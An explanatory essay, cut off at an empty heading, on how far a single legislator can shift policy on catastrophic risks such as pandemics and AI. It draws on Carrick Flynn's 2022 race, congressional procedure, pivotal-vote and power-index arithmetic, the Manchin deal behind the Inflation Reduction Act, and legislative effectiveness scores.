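# How much an individual legislator can shift policy on catastrophic risks

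## What would it mean for one legislator to make a difference?

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or seriously harm a large share of the people in a country or the world. The usual examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war and loss of control over advanced AI. Governments hold many of the tools for reducing these dangers, such as vaccine stockpiles, arms treaties and rules for AI companies, and legislatures decide which of them get money and legal force. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks therefore try to get informed candidates elected. Others with the same worry think the money and effort would do more elsewhere, for instance in persuading sitting legislators.

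The two camps argued in public over Carrick Flynn, a researcher who ran for the US House of Representatives in Oregon in 2022 and lost the Democratic primary. At Georgetown University, Flynn had helped draft a plan for $65.3 billion in new federal spending against future pandemics. The White House published a slightly modified version in September 2021, according to Politico's *The esoteric social movement behind this cycle’s most expensive House race* (2022), but Congress failed to fund it. Flynn's supporters, many of them from effective altruism (a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good), said that few members of Congress objected to the plan but nobody was fighting for it with any urgency. In their view, the issue lacked a champion, meaning a legislator who makes one issue a top priority and devotes staff time and bargaining power to it.

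Critics answered that a first-term member can change almost nothing. *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* (iamasockpuppet, 2022) pointed out that of 101 new representatives in the last full Congress, only 14 were the primary sponsor of a bill that passed. Flynn would have arrived when talks on that year's budget were mostly over. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House, which would have left him in the minority, and the most likely obstacle to the plan was the Senate, where a representative has no vote. The essay also cited two recent groups of newcomers, the Tea Party on the right and the Squad on the left, that failed to get their central demands passed.

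The point about timing is hard to rebut, but the count of 14 is a rough gauge because it omits any provision a new member added to someone else's bill. The comparison with the Tea Party and the Squad is weaker still, because those groups fought over health care and climate policy, where half of Congress was bound to resist them. Flynn's supporters expected little from his first two years and were counting on re-election and seniority, so the two sides disagreed less about the first term than they seemed to.

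### How a bill becomes law in the US Congress

Congress has two chambers. The House has 435 members with two-year terms, and the Senate has two members from each state with six-year terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path of a bill in detail. Any member may introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee that handles its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can take up, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks which ones to consider. The committee may hear witnesses on a bill the chair has picked. It then meets to amend the text (a markup) and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber.

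In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Most of those bills go through a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate, no amendments and a two-thirds vote. The rest need only a simple majority, but members debate them on terms written by the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats. The terms usually permit only amendments chosen beforehand, so a newcomer cannot count on being able to propose an idea on the floor. According to iamasockpuppet's figures, House leaders brought no bills to the floor in 2017 and 2018 under rules that let any member offer an amendment.

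In the Senate, by contrast, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so opponents can block a bill with a filibuster, by refusing to let the debate close. Closing it takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes out of 100. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) describes a recent case in which House Republicans, more or less on their own, passed a bill funding the whole Department of Homeland Security. Senate Republicans, who also had a majority, could not pass it and settled for a version that left out the immigration agencies at the centre of the dispute. Mesa's *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026 but remain four votes short of 60. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, can pass with 51 votes, within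 strict limits on their contents. Treaties, which matter for nuclear weapons, need two-thirds of the senators voting.

Senators often save time by agreeing unanimously to skip the formal rules. A single senator can object, and notice that a senator intends to do so is called a hold. The threat of delay gives each senator a kind of leverage that ordinary House members don't have.

Both chambers must then pass the bill in the same form, as the Congressional Research Service's *Conference Committee and Related Procedures* (2018) explains. They either send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee, whose members write a compromise for both chambers to vote on. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and rarely happens. A law that authorizes a programme does not normally fund it, so Congress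 also has to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill.

Someone other than the bill's author makes the decision at nearly every step. This makes the critics' case strong, at least for new members who don't chair a committee.

The obstacles differ in other legislatures. Most US state legislatures resemble Congress, with a governor in place of the president and no 60-vote rule, but their leaders can be even more powerful. In New York, a bill gets a vote only if the heads of the two chambers decide to hold one (Neyman 2025, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*). State laws can also have effects beyond the state. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote the first US laws on AI safety, according to a California State Senate press release, and Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) describes the states' rules as increasingly setting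 the national standard in practice. In the UK House of Commons, the government normally has a majority, ministers introduce most of the bills that pass, and party managers expect members to vote as instructed. Other members can introduce private members' bills, but the Commons sets aside little time for these, and much of a member's chance of influence depends on becoming a minister. Members of the European Parliament cannot formally propose laws. The European Commission proposes them, and the Parliament then amends the text and has to agree on it with the Council, where the national governments sit. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the Parliament's position on each proposal and can have a great deal of influence on that law.

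### Why legislatures may neglect catastrophic risks

Laws about catastrophes tend to set their thresholds far below a danger to a large share of a country's population. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, concerns "critical harm", which Neyman summarizes as roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A court can apply a threshold like that, but a law aimed at catastrophes will then also cover many accidents that are very bad but not catastrophic.

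Legislatures are likely to do too little about the larger dangers, for several reasons. Prevention benefits everyone a little, so no group gains enough to organize for it. Lee Harris, who covered the 2021 debate over a proposed $3.5 trillion spending bill for *The American Prospect*, found that pandemic prevention had no constituency ready to champion it, and that when negotiators need cuts, small items without popular backing go first, however cost-effective they are. The benefits are also hard to see, because voters don't notice an outbreak that was prevented, and an unused stockpile can look like waste. Finally, prevention costs money now, while the pandemic it would stop may be decades away and House members face voters every two years.

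Few voters seem to rank issues related to catastrophic risks first, though the evidence is thin. In a Pew survey that iamasockpuppet cites from around the time of Flynn's race, between 1% and 2% of Americans named foreign policy as the most important issue, and at most 1% named advances in computers and technology. Respondents named only their top issue, so the results don't show how many would support funding a pandemic programme. Priorities also change. By the summer of 2026, members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills on AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* (2026), and Representative Zoe Lofgren of California said that constituents were increasingly asking their members about it.

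Still, a legislator who champions preventing catastrophes may have an advantage, because few people oppose the goal and so many people can stop a bill. All that is missing may be someone willing to do the work. Some of the experts who spoke to Harris liked the obscurity of pandemic prevention because they thought $30 billion, less than 1% of the larger bill, could go through without a fight. iamasockpuppet agrees that there is little organized opposition and notes that Congress routinely passes useful bills on low-profile subjects, but concludes that outsiders can get such bills passed by working with both parties and don't need to hold the seats themselves.

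The same essay calls views on the pandemic response "highly polarized" and gives this as one reason the Senate had not acted, which casts doubt on the claim that nobody minds. Some of the disagreement over masks and lockdowns may have carried over to prevention. On AI, the claim is plainly wrong for any rule that binds companies. Neyman describes technology firms' lobbyists spending heavily to defeat the RAISE Act in Albany. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that when Bores, the act's sponsor, ran for Congress, super PACs (committees that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with a candidate) spent large sums against him. The absence of opponents is a better argument for funding disease surveillance than for regulating a rich industry.

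### Measuring a member against the replacement

Somebody will hold the seat whatever happens. The replacement is the person who would hold it if the candidate in question did not, and a member's effect is the difference between the two. For each policy, take the chance that it becomes law with this member in the seat, subtract the chance with the replacement there, and multiply by what the policy is worth. Then add up the results:

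**effect = Σ (chance with the member − chance with the replacement) × value of the policy**

Harmful policies have negative values, so a member gets credit for making a bad law less likely. If several other people might have won the seat, the chance that a policy passes under the replacement is the average of its chances under each of them, weighted by how likely each was to win.

A legislator's effect depends on who would otherwise have held the seat. Suppose Adams, a skilled legislator on the right committee, pushes for a programme to monitor sewage for new viruses. The programme would save 1,000 lives, and it has a 40% chance of becoming law with her in the seat. If she beat an indifferent rival, under whom the chance would have been 10%, her effect is 0.30 × 1,000, or 300 expected lives saved. If she instead beat Baker, a former health official who would have pushed for the same programme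 with a 39% chance of success, her effect is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 expected lives. In either case, a journalist writing about her career after the programme passed would probably credit her with all 1,000.

Suppose Adams also cares about laboratory inspections, which Baker has never thought about. An inspection law would save another 1,000 lives, and it has a 4% chance of passing with Adams and a 1% chance with Baker. Adams will almost certainly fail to pass it, but her work on it is still worth 30 lives in expectation, three times as much as the programme she is known for.

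Flynn's race partly resembled the Adams and Baker cases. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the primary. Carol Greenough, who asked her afterwards about pandemic prevention, reported that Salinas would welcome advice or lobbying from Flynn and other experts on what legislation to pursue. A friendly answer after a primary is weak evidence of what a politician will do, and a member who takes advice is not yet a champion. But her answer means the fair comparison was between Flynn and a receptive colleague, so the gap was smaller than his supporters implied when they spoke of an empty field.

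The comparison also changes over time. When almost nobody in Congress worked on AI, a member who did was adding something the replacement very probably would not have. In 2026, ambitious members of both parties are competing to lead on the subject, so the replacement may well introduce an AI bill too. The value of such a bill is less clear, since few of the hundreds introduced have passed. Representative Kevin Hern told NOTUS that Congress has "quite a deficiency" in people who understand the technology, and Fortune counted only a handful of members who take AI oversight seriously. An informed member may now differ from the replacement mainly in what the bill says and how long the member keeps pushing it.

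### Three claims that people run together

People who argue for electing informed candidates tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that individual seats matter, that informed people act differently in them, and that funding lawful campaigns for such candidates is a good use of money.

Whether it matters who holds a seat depends on the rules and on how close the votes are. In January 2022, with the Senate split 50–50, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema joined Republicans to defeat their own party's attempt to weaken the filibuster, as Mesa recounts. Two different Democrats in those seats might have changed how the Senate works. The episode doesn't show whether a legislator's expertise matters, since neither senator's vote depended on special knowledge.

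To show that informed legislators behave differently, we would have to compare them with less informed legislators in similar seats. Party leaders and voters push both groups in the same direction, and most of their votes concern other subjects. Jay Obernolte, a former computer scientist and game developer who leads on AI for House Republicans, told NOTUS that colleagues listen to members with a technical background. That is plausible, but it is one legislator's account of his own influence, and we can't compare him with whoever would otherwise have held his seat.

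The claim about money requires the most evidence, because even if an informed member would do a great deal of good, donors still have to consider how much their money raises the chance of winning and what else it could buy. Flynn lost "not for lack of funding", as one of his donors wrote in *Coming around to political donations* (2026). Bores lost his primary in June 2026 after AI-backed super PACs had spent millions on both sides. These defeats are evidence about the odds in expensive primaries, but not about what either man would have done in Congress.

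Campaigns can also harm the cause they are meant to help. In the essay, iamasockpuppet feared that running candidates would give their opponents a reason to attack the cause, and would tie it to the Democratic Party when most legislation needs votes from both parties. Some readers replied that this was an argument against a movement fielding candidates under its own name, and that individuals could still run as ordinary politicians who happen to care about pandemics. iamasockpuppet thought legislators had enough influence to be worth lobbying, and that lobbying was a better use of the money than campaigns.

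## How often does one vote decide the outcome?

A member can change policy most directly by casting a pivotal vote, one that decides the result because the other votes are evenly split or one short of the threshold. Most votes are not that close. When the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, no single senator's absence would have changed the result.

### The arithmetic for a chamber of 435

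In the US House, a member's vote decides a bill only if the other 434 members split 217 to 217. Her yes then passes it by one vote, and her no defeats it. To estimate how often this happens, suppose that each of the others votes yes with probability p, independently of everyone else. Any particular set of 217 supporters and 217 opponents has probability p²¹⁷ × (1 − p)²¹⁷. The number of such sets is C(434, 217), the number of ways to choose 217 people from 434. The chance of an even split is therefore:

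**P = C(434, 217) × p²¹⁷ × (1 − p)²¹⁷**

If every member is as likely to vote yes as no, p is ½ and P is C(434, 217) ÷ 2⁴³⁴. By Stirling's approximation, a standard formula for large factorials, P is approximately √(2/(π × 434)), or about 3.8%, so one member would decide roughly one vote in 26.

The 3.8% chance drops quickly if members lean one way. If each member votes yes with probability p, the chance is 3.8% multiplied by (4p(1 − p))²¹⁷. If p is 55%, 4p(1 − p) is 0.99 and 0.99²¹⁷ is about 0.11, so the chance is about 0.4%, or one vote in 230. The other members then cast 239 yes votes on average, typically give or take 10, so a total of exactly 217 is unusual. If p is 60%, the chance is about 1 in 180,000.

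Both calculations assume that members vote independently, with a known probability p of voting yes. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, call this model standard but unrealistic for elections, because it predicts much closer results than real ones. With a million voters, it predicts a typical margin of about 0.1 percentage points. We also usually don't know p in advance. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then every total from 0 to 434 yes votes is equally likely, and the chance of an even split is 1 in 435, or about 0.2%. The chance is then inversely proportional to the number of voters, rather than to its square root. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, found roughly that pattern in American and European elections.

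A legislature also differs from the model because its members belong to parties. Suppose the majority party has 220 members who all vote yes, and the other 215 members vote no. The bill would pass even if two members of the majority defected, so nobody's vote is pivotal. If the majority has only 218 seats, any one of its members can defeat the bill by switching. A difference of two seats changes each majority member's chance of being pivotal from zero to 100%, so neither 3.8% nor 0.4% is accurate in either case.

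*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) gives an example with nine voters who each decide by coin toss. Without blocs, each voter is decisive 27.3% of the time. If five of them hold a majority vote among themselves and then all vote for the winning side, each of the five is decisive when the other four in the bloc split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. The four outsiders are never decisive. If a House party of 219 members chose its position the same way and always voted together, each member would be decisive 5.4% of the time and legislators outside the party never would be. Real parties don't toss coins or hold a secret ballot on each bill, but the example shows why a member of the majority may have more influence in a party meeting than on the floor.

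### Power indices

Political scientists and mathematicians use the Banzhaf index to estimate the power that voting rules give each office. They list every combination of supporters large enough to pass a bill, and count how often a given member's departure would make the bill fail. The member's score is their share of all such cases. The index treats all combinations as equally likely, so it has the same weakness as the coin-toss model.

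Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed a different count. They supposed that members join a bill's supporters one at a time. A member's score is the share of all possible orders in which he or she brings the total up to the threshold.

The choice of index matters a good deal. The Mathematics Democracy Institute calculates that the US president has 16% of the power over legislation on the Shapley–Shubik index but 4% on the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf figures for the whole Senate and the whole House are 33% and 63%, or about 0.33% per senator and 0.14% per representative. However, Powers (2017) proved in *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* that, in the standard model, any index of this kind ranks the president above a senator and a senator above a representative.

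This gives a donor some reason to prefer a Senate seat to a House seat if the two cost the same, but they rarely do. The indices can't be used to compare a member with the replacement, because they depend only on the rules. Two people with opposite views would get the same score in the same seat.

### Members at particular points on the spectrum

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) places legislators on a line from liberal to conservative by their policy preferences to identify whose consent a bill needs. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Krehbiel argues that the pivotal vote is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

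Senators can be ranked from 1, the most liberal, to 100, the most conservative. Under a liberal president, a bill that moves policy to the left needs 60 votes to end a filibuster. Its support comes from the left, so the last vote it needs is that of senator 60, the filibuster pivot. A bill that moves policy to the right will be vetoed, and overriding the veto takes 67 votes. Those come from the right, so the last vote needed is that of senator 34, the veto pivot. If current policy lies between the views of these two senators, senator 60 will oppose any move to the left and senator 34 any move to the right, so the policy stays where it is. The House has its own veto pivot, which can widen this zone of gridlock.

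In this model, replacing senator 10 with somebody of similar views changes nothing. Replacing senator 10 with a strong conservative moves everyone in between down one place, so the old senator 61 becomes the filibuster pivot. That matters only if senators 60 and 61 have different views. A new senator makes a large difference when their views fall near a pivot where neighbouring senators are far apart.

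The model also explains why a bill can pass by a comfortable margin after hard bargaining. According to Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, a set of student notes on the book, one fact the model is meant to explain is that winning coalitions are nearly always bipartisan and larger than necessary. Sponsors may have rewritten a bill until senator 60 could accept it, and the changes may have made it acceptable to several more senators too.

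Evidence is mixed for Krehbiel's main prediction, that Congress passes fewer laws when the zone of gridlock is wider. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) notes that earlier tests gave it little support, but finds support once it separates laws that split the left and right from laws that don't. Pandemic surveillance may well belong to the second group. If so, a member's left–right position does little to predict whether they will be the last supporter a surveillance bill needs.

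### Which party wins and which person wins

Krehbiel's model leaves out parties, but a candidate's party is the best guide to how they will vote. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would exaggerate the effect of party, since the two tend to represent different kinds of places. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler 2004) avoids this problem with a close-election comparison, which contrasts districts that one party narrowly won with districts it narrowly lost. When the margin is a percentage point or two, luck largely decides the winner, so the two groups of districts should otherwise be alike.

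"Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?" uses 915 cases from House elections between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat received 48% to 52% of the vote. It measures voting records with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that picks about 20 prominent votes in each Congress and rates members from 0 to 100. Democrats who narrowly won scored 47.6 points higher on average than Republicans who narrowly won, which is roughly equivalent to voting differently on nine or ten of the 20 votes.

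The study's main question was whether the fear of losing pulls members towards the centre. A party that narrowly won a seat was 48 percentage points more likely to win it next time than if it had narrowly lost. If candidates don't respond to their chances of winning, the gap in voting records after the next election should be about 23 points (0.48 × 47.6), because only the parties' chances of winning would change. If candidates moderate when they are weak, the gap should be larger, because the advantage of holding the seat would let the incumbent party's candidate vote in a more partisan way. The actual gap was 21 points, which was not statistically different from 23. In the paper's terms, voters "elect" policies by choosing between two candidates and do not "affect" what either candidate will do.

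The districts on either side of the line were similar in income, education and earlier voting records, which supports the assumption that chance decided who won. The result also held with two other measures of voting, one based on all roll calls. Button (2018), in *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”*, repeated the analysis with newer methods and data up to 2012 and got the same result.

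So it matters a lot which party's candidate wins a close general election. If an informed Democrat beats a Republican, most of the resulting change in votes will be on taxes, health care and other subjects that divide the parties, and most of it would also have happened with an ordinary Democrat. A donor therefore can't use the 47.6 points to estimate what an informed candidate adds over another candidate of the same party, which is the choice in most primaries. Lee and colleagues do report considerable variation within each party, and they suggest that primaries may shape policy more than general elections do. But their design cannot separate a member's own convictions from pressure by party leaders, and it covers only votes, not the earlier work on a bill.

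### Joe Manchin and the Inflation Reduction Act

In 2021 and 2022 the Senate was split 50–50, and Vice President Kamala Harris could break ties for the Democrats. Under budget reconciliation, Democrats could pass President Biden's main spending bill, Build Back Better, without any Republican votes, but only if every Democrat supported it. In late 2021 Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, refused to support the $2.4 trillion bill because of its cost, according to the Washington Examiner's *Manchin says Build Back Better is dead, announces deal on inflation*.

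On Friday, 15 July 2022, Joe Manchin told a radio host that inflation was too high and that he wanted to wait until September. Bloomberg Law's *Manchin-Schumer Shock Deal Began in Basement, Unfolded in Secret* (2022) recounts that by the following Monday he was negotiating again with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. By then Democrats had narrowed their plans to health insurance subsidies and drug prices. Snell's *After Spiking Earlier Talks, Manchin Agrees to a New Deal on Climate* (2022) reported that the deal the two men announced on 27 July put climate and taxes back in. Biden signed it into law as the Inflation Reduction Act on 16 August.

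The final bill dropped the larger bill's universal pre-kindergarten, Medicaid expansion and paid family leave, according to Good Morning America. It also dropped the Civilian Climate Corps, a jobs programme modelled on the New Deal. It kept about $369 billion for climate and clean energy over ten years (Fortune, 2022). According to the Conference Board, its other main provisions included three more years of health insurance subsidies, a power for Medicare to negotiate drug prices and a 15% minimum tax on corporations. Manchin also wanted continued support for fossil fuels, and the Star Tribune's *The two-week scramble that saved Democrats' climate agenda* describes the bill as meeting that demand.

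Manchin's effect depends on who would otherwise have held his seat. With an ordinary Democrat there, much more of Build Back Better would probably have passed, so by that comparison Manchin's effect was to remove those programmes. But Donald Trump had won West Virginia by 39 points in 2020, and the likely alternative was a Republican. Democrats would then have had 49 votes and no majority, and the Inflation Reduction Act would not have passed.

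Formally, every Democratic senator had the same power to sink the bill. Most couldn't use it, because they badly wanted the bill to pass and everyone knew it. Manchin could plausibly walk away, and had already done so. Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona was in a similar position. She had no part in the secret talks, but according to NBC News' *How Democrats’ surprise climate and health care bill came together*, she knew that Manchin and Schumer would need her for the fiftieth vote.

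### Withholding a vote in a narrow majority

One of Carrick Flynn's defenders hoped Flynn could use the same kind of leverage for a better purpose. If Democrats had a narrow House majority, he could refuse to vote for a large spending bill until it included money for AI safety. Party leaders already put hundreds of local projects into such bills to win members' votes, and a few hundred million dollars for reducing catastrophic risks would be a small addition.

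Withholding a vote works only on a bill that leaders want and cannot pass without the member. If the opposition is united, one holdout can block a bill when the House majority has 218 seats, but it takes three when the majority has 220. After the November 2026 elections, Mesa put Senate Democrats at 56 votes, four short of 60. Their leaders could therefore lose five votes and still pass a reconciliation bill, which needs 51. Leaders can also seek votes from the other party. They often find them for must-pass bills, such as the annual defence authorization, so a lone holdout has little leverage on those bills.

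Everyone else whose consent the bill needs has to accept the demand. A modest sum for disease surveillance might be acceptable, and reconciliation rules allow spending. A law requiring AI companies to test their models would probably violate those rules, and the leaders might lose other votes by including it.

The member must also be willing to let the bill fail, which is the hardest condition for a champion to meet. Suppose Adams, the legislator in the earlier example, thinks that a spending bill would save 5,000 lives through its health programmes. By threatening to vote against it, she could raise the chance of adding her sewage-monitoring programme, worth 1,000 lives, by 20 percentage points, a gain of 200 expected lives. If the threat also raises the chance that the whole bill collapses by 4 points, the expected loss is 200 lives, which cancels the gain. The more good she thinks the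 bill does, the less reason her leaders have to believe her threat. Manchin did not have this problem because he disliked much of what he was holding up.

Even when a threat works, leaders can punish the member by keeping her later bills off the floor, denying her a good committee seat or helping a challenger in the next primary. In December 2012, House Republican leaders took important committee seats away from four members who had repeatedly defied them. A newcomer has more to lose from this than a senator near retirement, particularly if most of her influence is expected to come from seniority, as Flynn's supporters hoped. It would make more sense to save the threat for a rare and very important bill.

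Leaders also have to consider that a concession to one member invites demands from others, since in a majority of 218, all 218 members can make the same threat. Members can gain influence for a while by forming a small group. In Gelman's nine-voter example, three voters who agree to act together raise their chance of being decisive from 27.3% to 39.1%, while the chance for each of the other six falls to 15.6%. Those six then have a reason to form their own groups. Once all nine are in groups of three, everyone's chance is 25%, lower than the original 27.3%.

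## How does one member get a provision into law, and which members succeed?

Any member can write a bill, even though few ever cast the deciding vote on one. Getting it enacted is harder. Congress now enacts more members' bills as parts of other bills than on their own, which gives junior members a better chance than you would guess from a list of laws and their sponsors, but also makes it harder to tell who was responsible for each provision.

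### From draft to statute

Suppose Adams, the House member in the earlier examples, wants to put her sewage-monitoring programme into law. The House's own lawyers help her draft a bill, and she looks for a cosponsor, a colleague who formally signs on in support, from the other party. Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2023) found that from 1973 to 2016, members who drew more of their cosponsors from the opposing party were much more successful, whether they were in the majority or the minority. Volden and Wiseman run the Center for Effective Lawmaking, which produces much of the data on this subject. A paper in the centre's *Working Paper Series* finds the same overall pattern in 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures.

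Uncontroversial bills may explain some of this pattern, since they attract cosponsors from the other party and would have passed more easily anyway. Curry and Roberts (2024) offer better evidence that relationships matter. Republicans who voted in January 2021 against certifying presidential electoral votes lost Democratic collaborators, and their effectiveness fell sharply over the next two years.

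The House sends Adams's bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles public health. If she sits on that committee, she can press the chair for a hearing, and at a markup she can offer her text as an amendment to another bill. If she doesn't, she has to find a committee member who will do these things for her. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Being an Effective Lawmaker from Day One*, report that the most effective ordinary members mostly write bills that go to their own committees. They advise a new member whose committee doesn't handle her subject to change subject, which is hard for someone who ran for Congress because of pandemics.

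Adams also needs a senator to introduce a matching bill, and she may have to weaken the programme to keep her allies. One study estimated where 1,007 bills stood on the political spectrum and found that effective lawmakers proposed bills close to the middle of the chamber, even when they would have preferred something else (Crosson, Lorenz and Furnas 2025, in a newer edition of the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Published and Forthcoming Papers*).

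If the committee does not act, Adams can try to add the programme to a must-pass bill. She might rewrite the programme to cover military bases, so that it fits in the annual defence authorization, and ask an ally on the Armed Services Committee to offer it at the markup. She could also propose it as a floor amendment, if the Rules Committee lets her. House leaders often group uncontroversial amendments and pass dozens in a single vote.

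The provision still has to survive negotiations between the two chambers. In recent years the leaders of the two armed services committees have usually settled the defence bill in private rather than in a formal conference. They consult the committees responsible for each subject and often drop a provision if a senior member there objects. Reynolds and Hanson (2023) found similar gatekeeping in large spending bills. Ordinary members could get unrelated proposals added, but the committees responsible for the subject kept control over what went in, and the process was bipartisan.

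A bill on catastrophic risks took this route in 2022. Rob Portman, a Republican senator, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in June to require the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic risks and plan for them. Readers of a forum for effective altruists welcomed the bill in *New US Senate Bill on X-Risk Mitigation*. Congress included a version in the defence authorization that December. Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee and Portman was its most senior Republican, so they controlled several of the steps at which Adams would have to ask for help.

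### Where provisions usually die

On average, about 4% of the bills that members introduce become law, and most of the others die in committee. Passing one chamber improves a bill's chances. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman 2024) followed the House bills that reached the Senate in three successive Congresses from 2017 to 2023, more than 700 in each. In each Congress, 28% became law on their own and another 7% to 12% became law inside other bills, but 56% to 61% died without any action in the Senate.

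No more than 5% of the House bills died on the Senate floor, where a filibuster would stop them. That figure understates the filibuster's effect, because committee chairs have little reason to spend time on a bill they expect opponents to block.

Bills by senators followed a different pattern. About 550 got past committee in each of the three Congresses, and the share of these that died in the Senate fell from 49% to 37% over the period. The share sent to the House as separate bills stayed at about 45%, while the number that senators put into larger packages rose from 36 to 102.

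Few health bills became law even in the Congress of 2019–21, which had to deal with Covid-19. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Health Policy Legislative Effectiveness Scores* counts 1,166 health bills in the House, of which 15 became law, and 663 in the Senate, of which three did. Yet Congress passed emergency laws within weeks of the outbreak. Nita Lowey, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, was the formal sponsor of two of them, according to the center's *Highlights from the New 116th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*. Counting laws by sponsor credits Lowey with everything in both laws, including anything other members wrote.

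### The legislative effectiveness score

Volden and Wiseman summarize each member's record in a legislative effectiveness score. As the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology* explains, they follow every bill through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the sponsor's chamber and enactment. A commemorative bill, such as one that renames a post office, has a weight of 1. A substantive bill has a weight of 5, or 10 if it also received a certain amount of coverage, mainly in the *Congressional Quarterly* publications. At each stage, they divide the member's weighted total by the total for the whole chamber. The score for a chamber of N members is then:

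**score = (N ÷ 5) × the sum, over the five stages, of (the member's weighted bills ÷ all members' weighted bills)**

Multiplying by N ÷ 5 makes the average score 1. Suppose House members introduce 10,000 bills, all substantive, and 200 become law. With 435 members, N ÷ 5 is 87, so introducing one bill adds about 0.009 (87 ÷ 10,000) to the sponsor's score. Getting one bill enacted adds about 0.44 (87 ÷ 200) for the final stage alone. A member therefore can't score well just by introducing many bills.

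The score does not measure how much good a law does. A little-noticed law that set up a national system for detecting new viruses would have a weight of 5, the same as a routine increase in veterans' benefits. Supporters of pandemic prevention often hope to pass their proposals quietly, but doing so would add little to a member's score.

Volden and Wiseman also calculate a benchmark for each member, using a regression that predicts the score from seniority, membership of the majority party, and whether the member chairs a committee or subcommittee. They count a member as exceeding expectations if the member's score is more than 1.5 times the benchmark, and as falling below expectations if it is less than half the benchmark. The averages in the table come from the 2019–21 report and *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025).

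| Chamber and Congress | Minority party | Majority party | Committee chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 2019–21 | 0.53 | 1.40 | 3.08 |
| House, 2023–25 | 0.55 | 1.44 | 2.47 |
| Senate, 2019–21 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.43 |
| Senate, 2023–25 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 1.51 |

In the House, members of the majority score more than two and a half times as high as members of the minority. Most of the gap arises in committee. Volden and Wiseman's *Who Are the Most Effective Lawmakers in Congress?* found that committees were three to five times more likely to hold hearings on, mark up and approve majority members' bills than minority members' bills. Minority members' bills that reached the House floor passed more often than the majority's, presumably because only the least controversial ones got that far.

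A champion's prospects in the House therefore depend heavily on which party wins the chamber, which no single candidate can control. Majority status matters much less in the Senate, where Gary Peters had the highest score in 2019–21 while in the minority. Ten of his bills became law, and each had at least one Republican cosponsor.

Senior members also score higher. Committee chairs still do far better than ordinary members, but they pass fewer laws than they used to. House chairs averaged 1.05 laws each in 2023–25, the lowest average for any Congress since 1973. Volden and Wiseman attribute the decline to reforms in the 1990s that moved power from committees to party leaders.

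### Members in their first term

*EA Shouldn’t Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* says that only 14 of 101 new representatives sponsored a bill that passed. This matches a count by Quorum, a company that tracks legislation. Quorum found that in the Congress of 2019–21, three new House members had sponsored more than one law and 11 had sponsored exactly one. Together, these 14 had sponsored 18 laws, or 0.18 per new member. The average for all House members by the end of that Congress was about 0.5.

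However, Quorum made its count just before the November 2020 election, when Congress still had two months left and a good deal to pass. In the Center for Effective Lawmaking's final data, Elaine Luria has four laws, one more than Quorum found, and Joe Neguse, another newcomer, has three, though Quorum did not list him among the members with more than one. So the true number of newcomers with a law is at least 14 and probably higher. That Congress also passed few laws overall, which the Pew Research Center attributes partly to conflict between a Democratic House and a Republican Senate.

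Some of these laws were minor. Luria and Antonio Delgado, another of the three, each had one that renamed a post office. The critics' conclusion is still right after the correction, because most newcomers don't pass a bill of their own. In 2023–25 the average new House member introduced fewer than 20 bills, of which fewer than two passed the House and fewer than one became law.

A few new members do much better. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, a Democrat in the minority, got two of her 30 bills enacted in her first term. Volden and Wiseman rated 12 of that year's new representatives as exceeding expectations, and all 12 had at least one bill become law, either on its own or as part of another bill. The expectations are low, though, and Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico exceeded them with an effectiveness score of 0.82, below the House average.

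Successful newcomers hire a chief of staff or legislative director with long experience on Capitol Hill and concentrate on a few subjects, according to Volden and Wiseman's *Being an Effective Lawmaker from Day One*. The most effective House members introduce about 60% of their bills in one area, but fewer than a fifth of members of Congress specialize as much as Volden and Wiseman recommend. Members also do better if they keep reintroducing a bill, since those whose bills die on the floor in one Congress are more likely to pass bills in later ones.

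These findings are encouraging for someone who wants to spend a career on pandemics or AI, but they are correlations. Members who specialize may succeed partly because they already knew the subject or had a seat on the right committee. An ambitious replacement can also hire experienced staff.

### Bills that become law inside other bills

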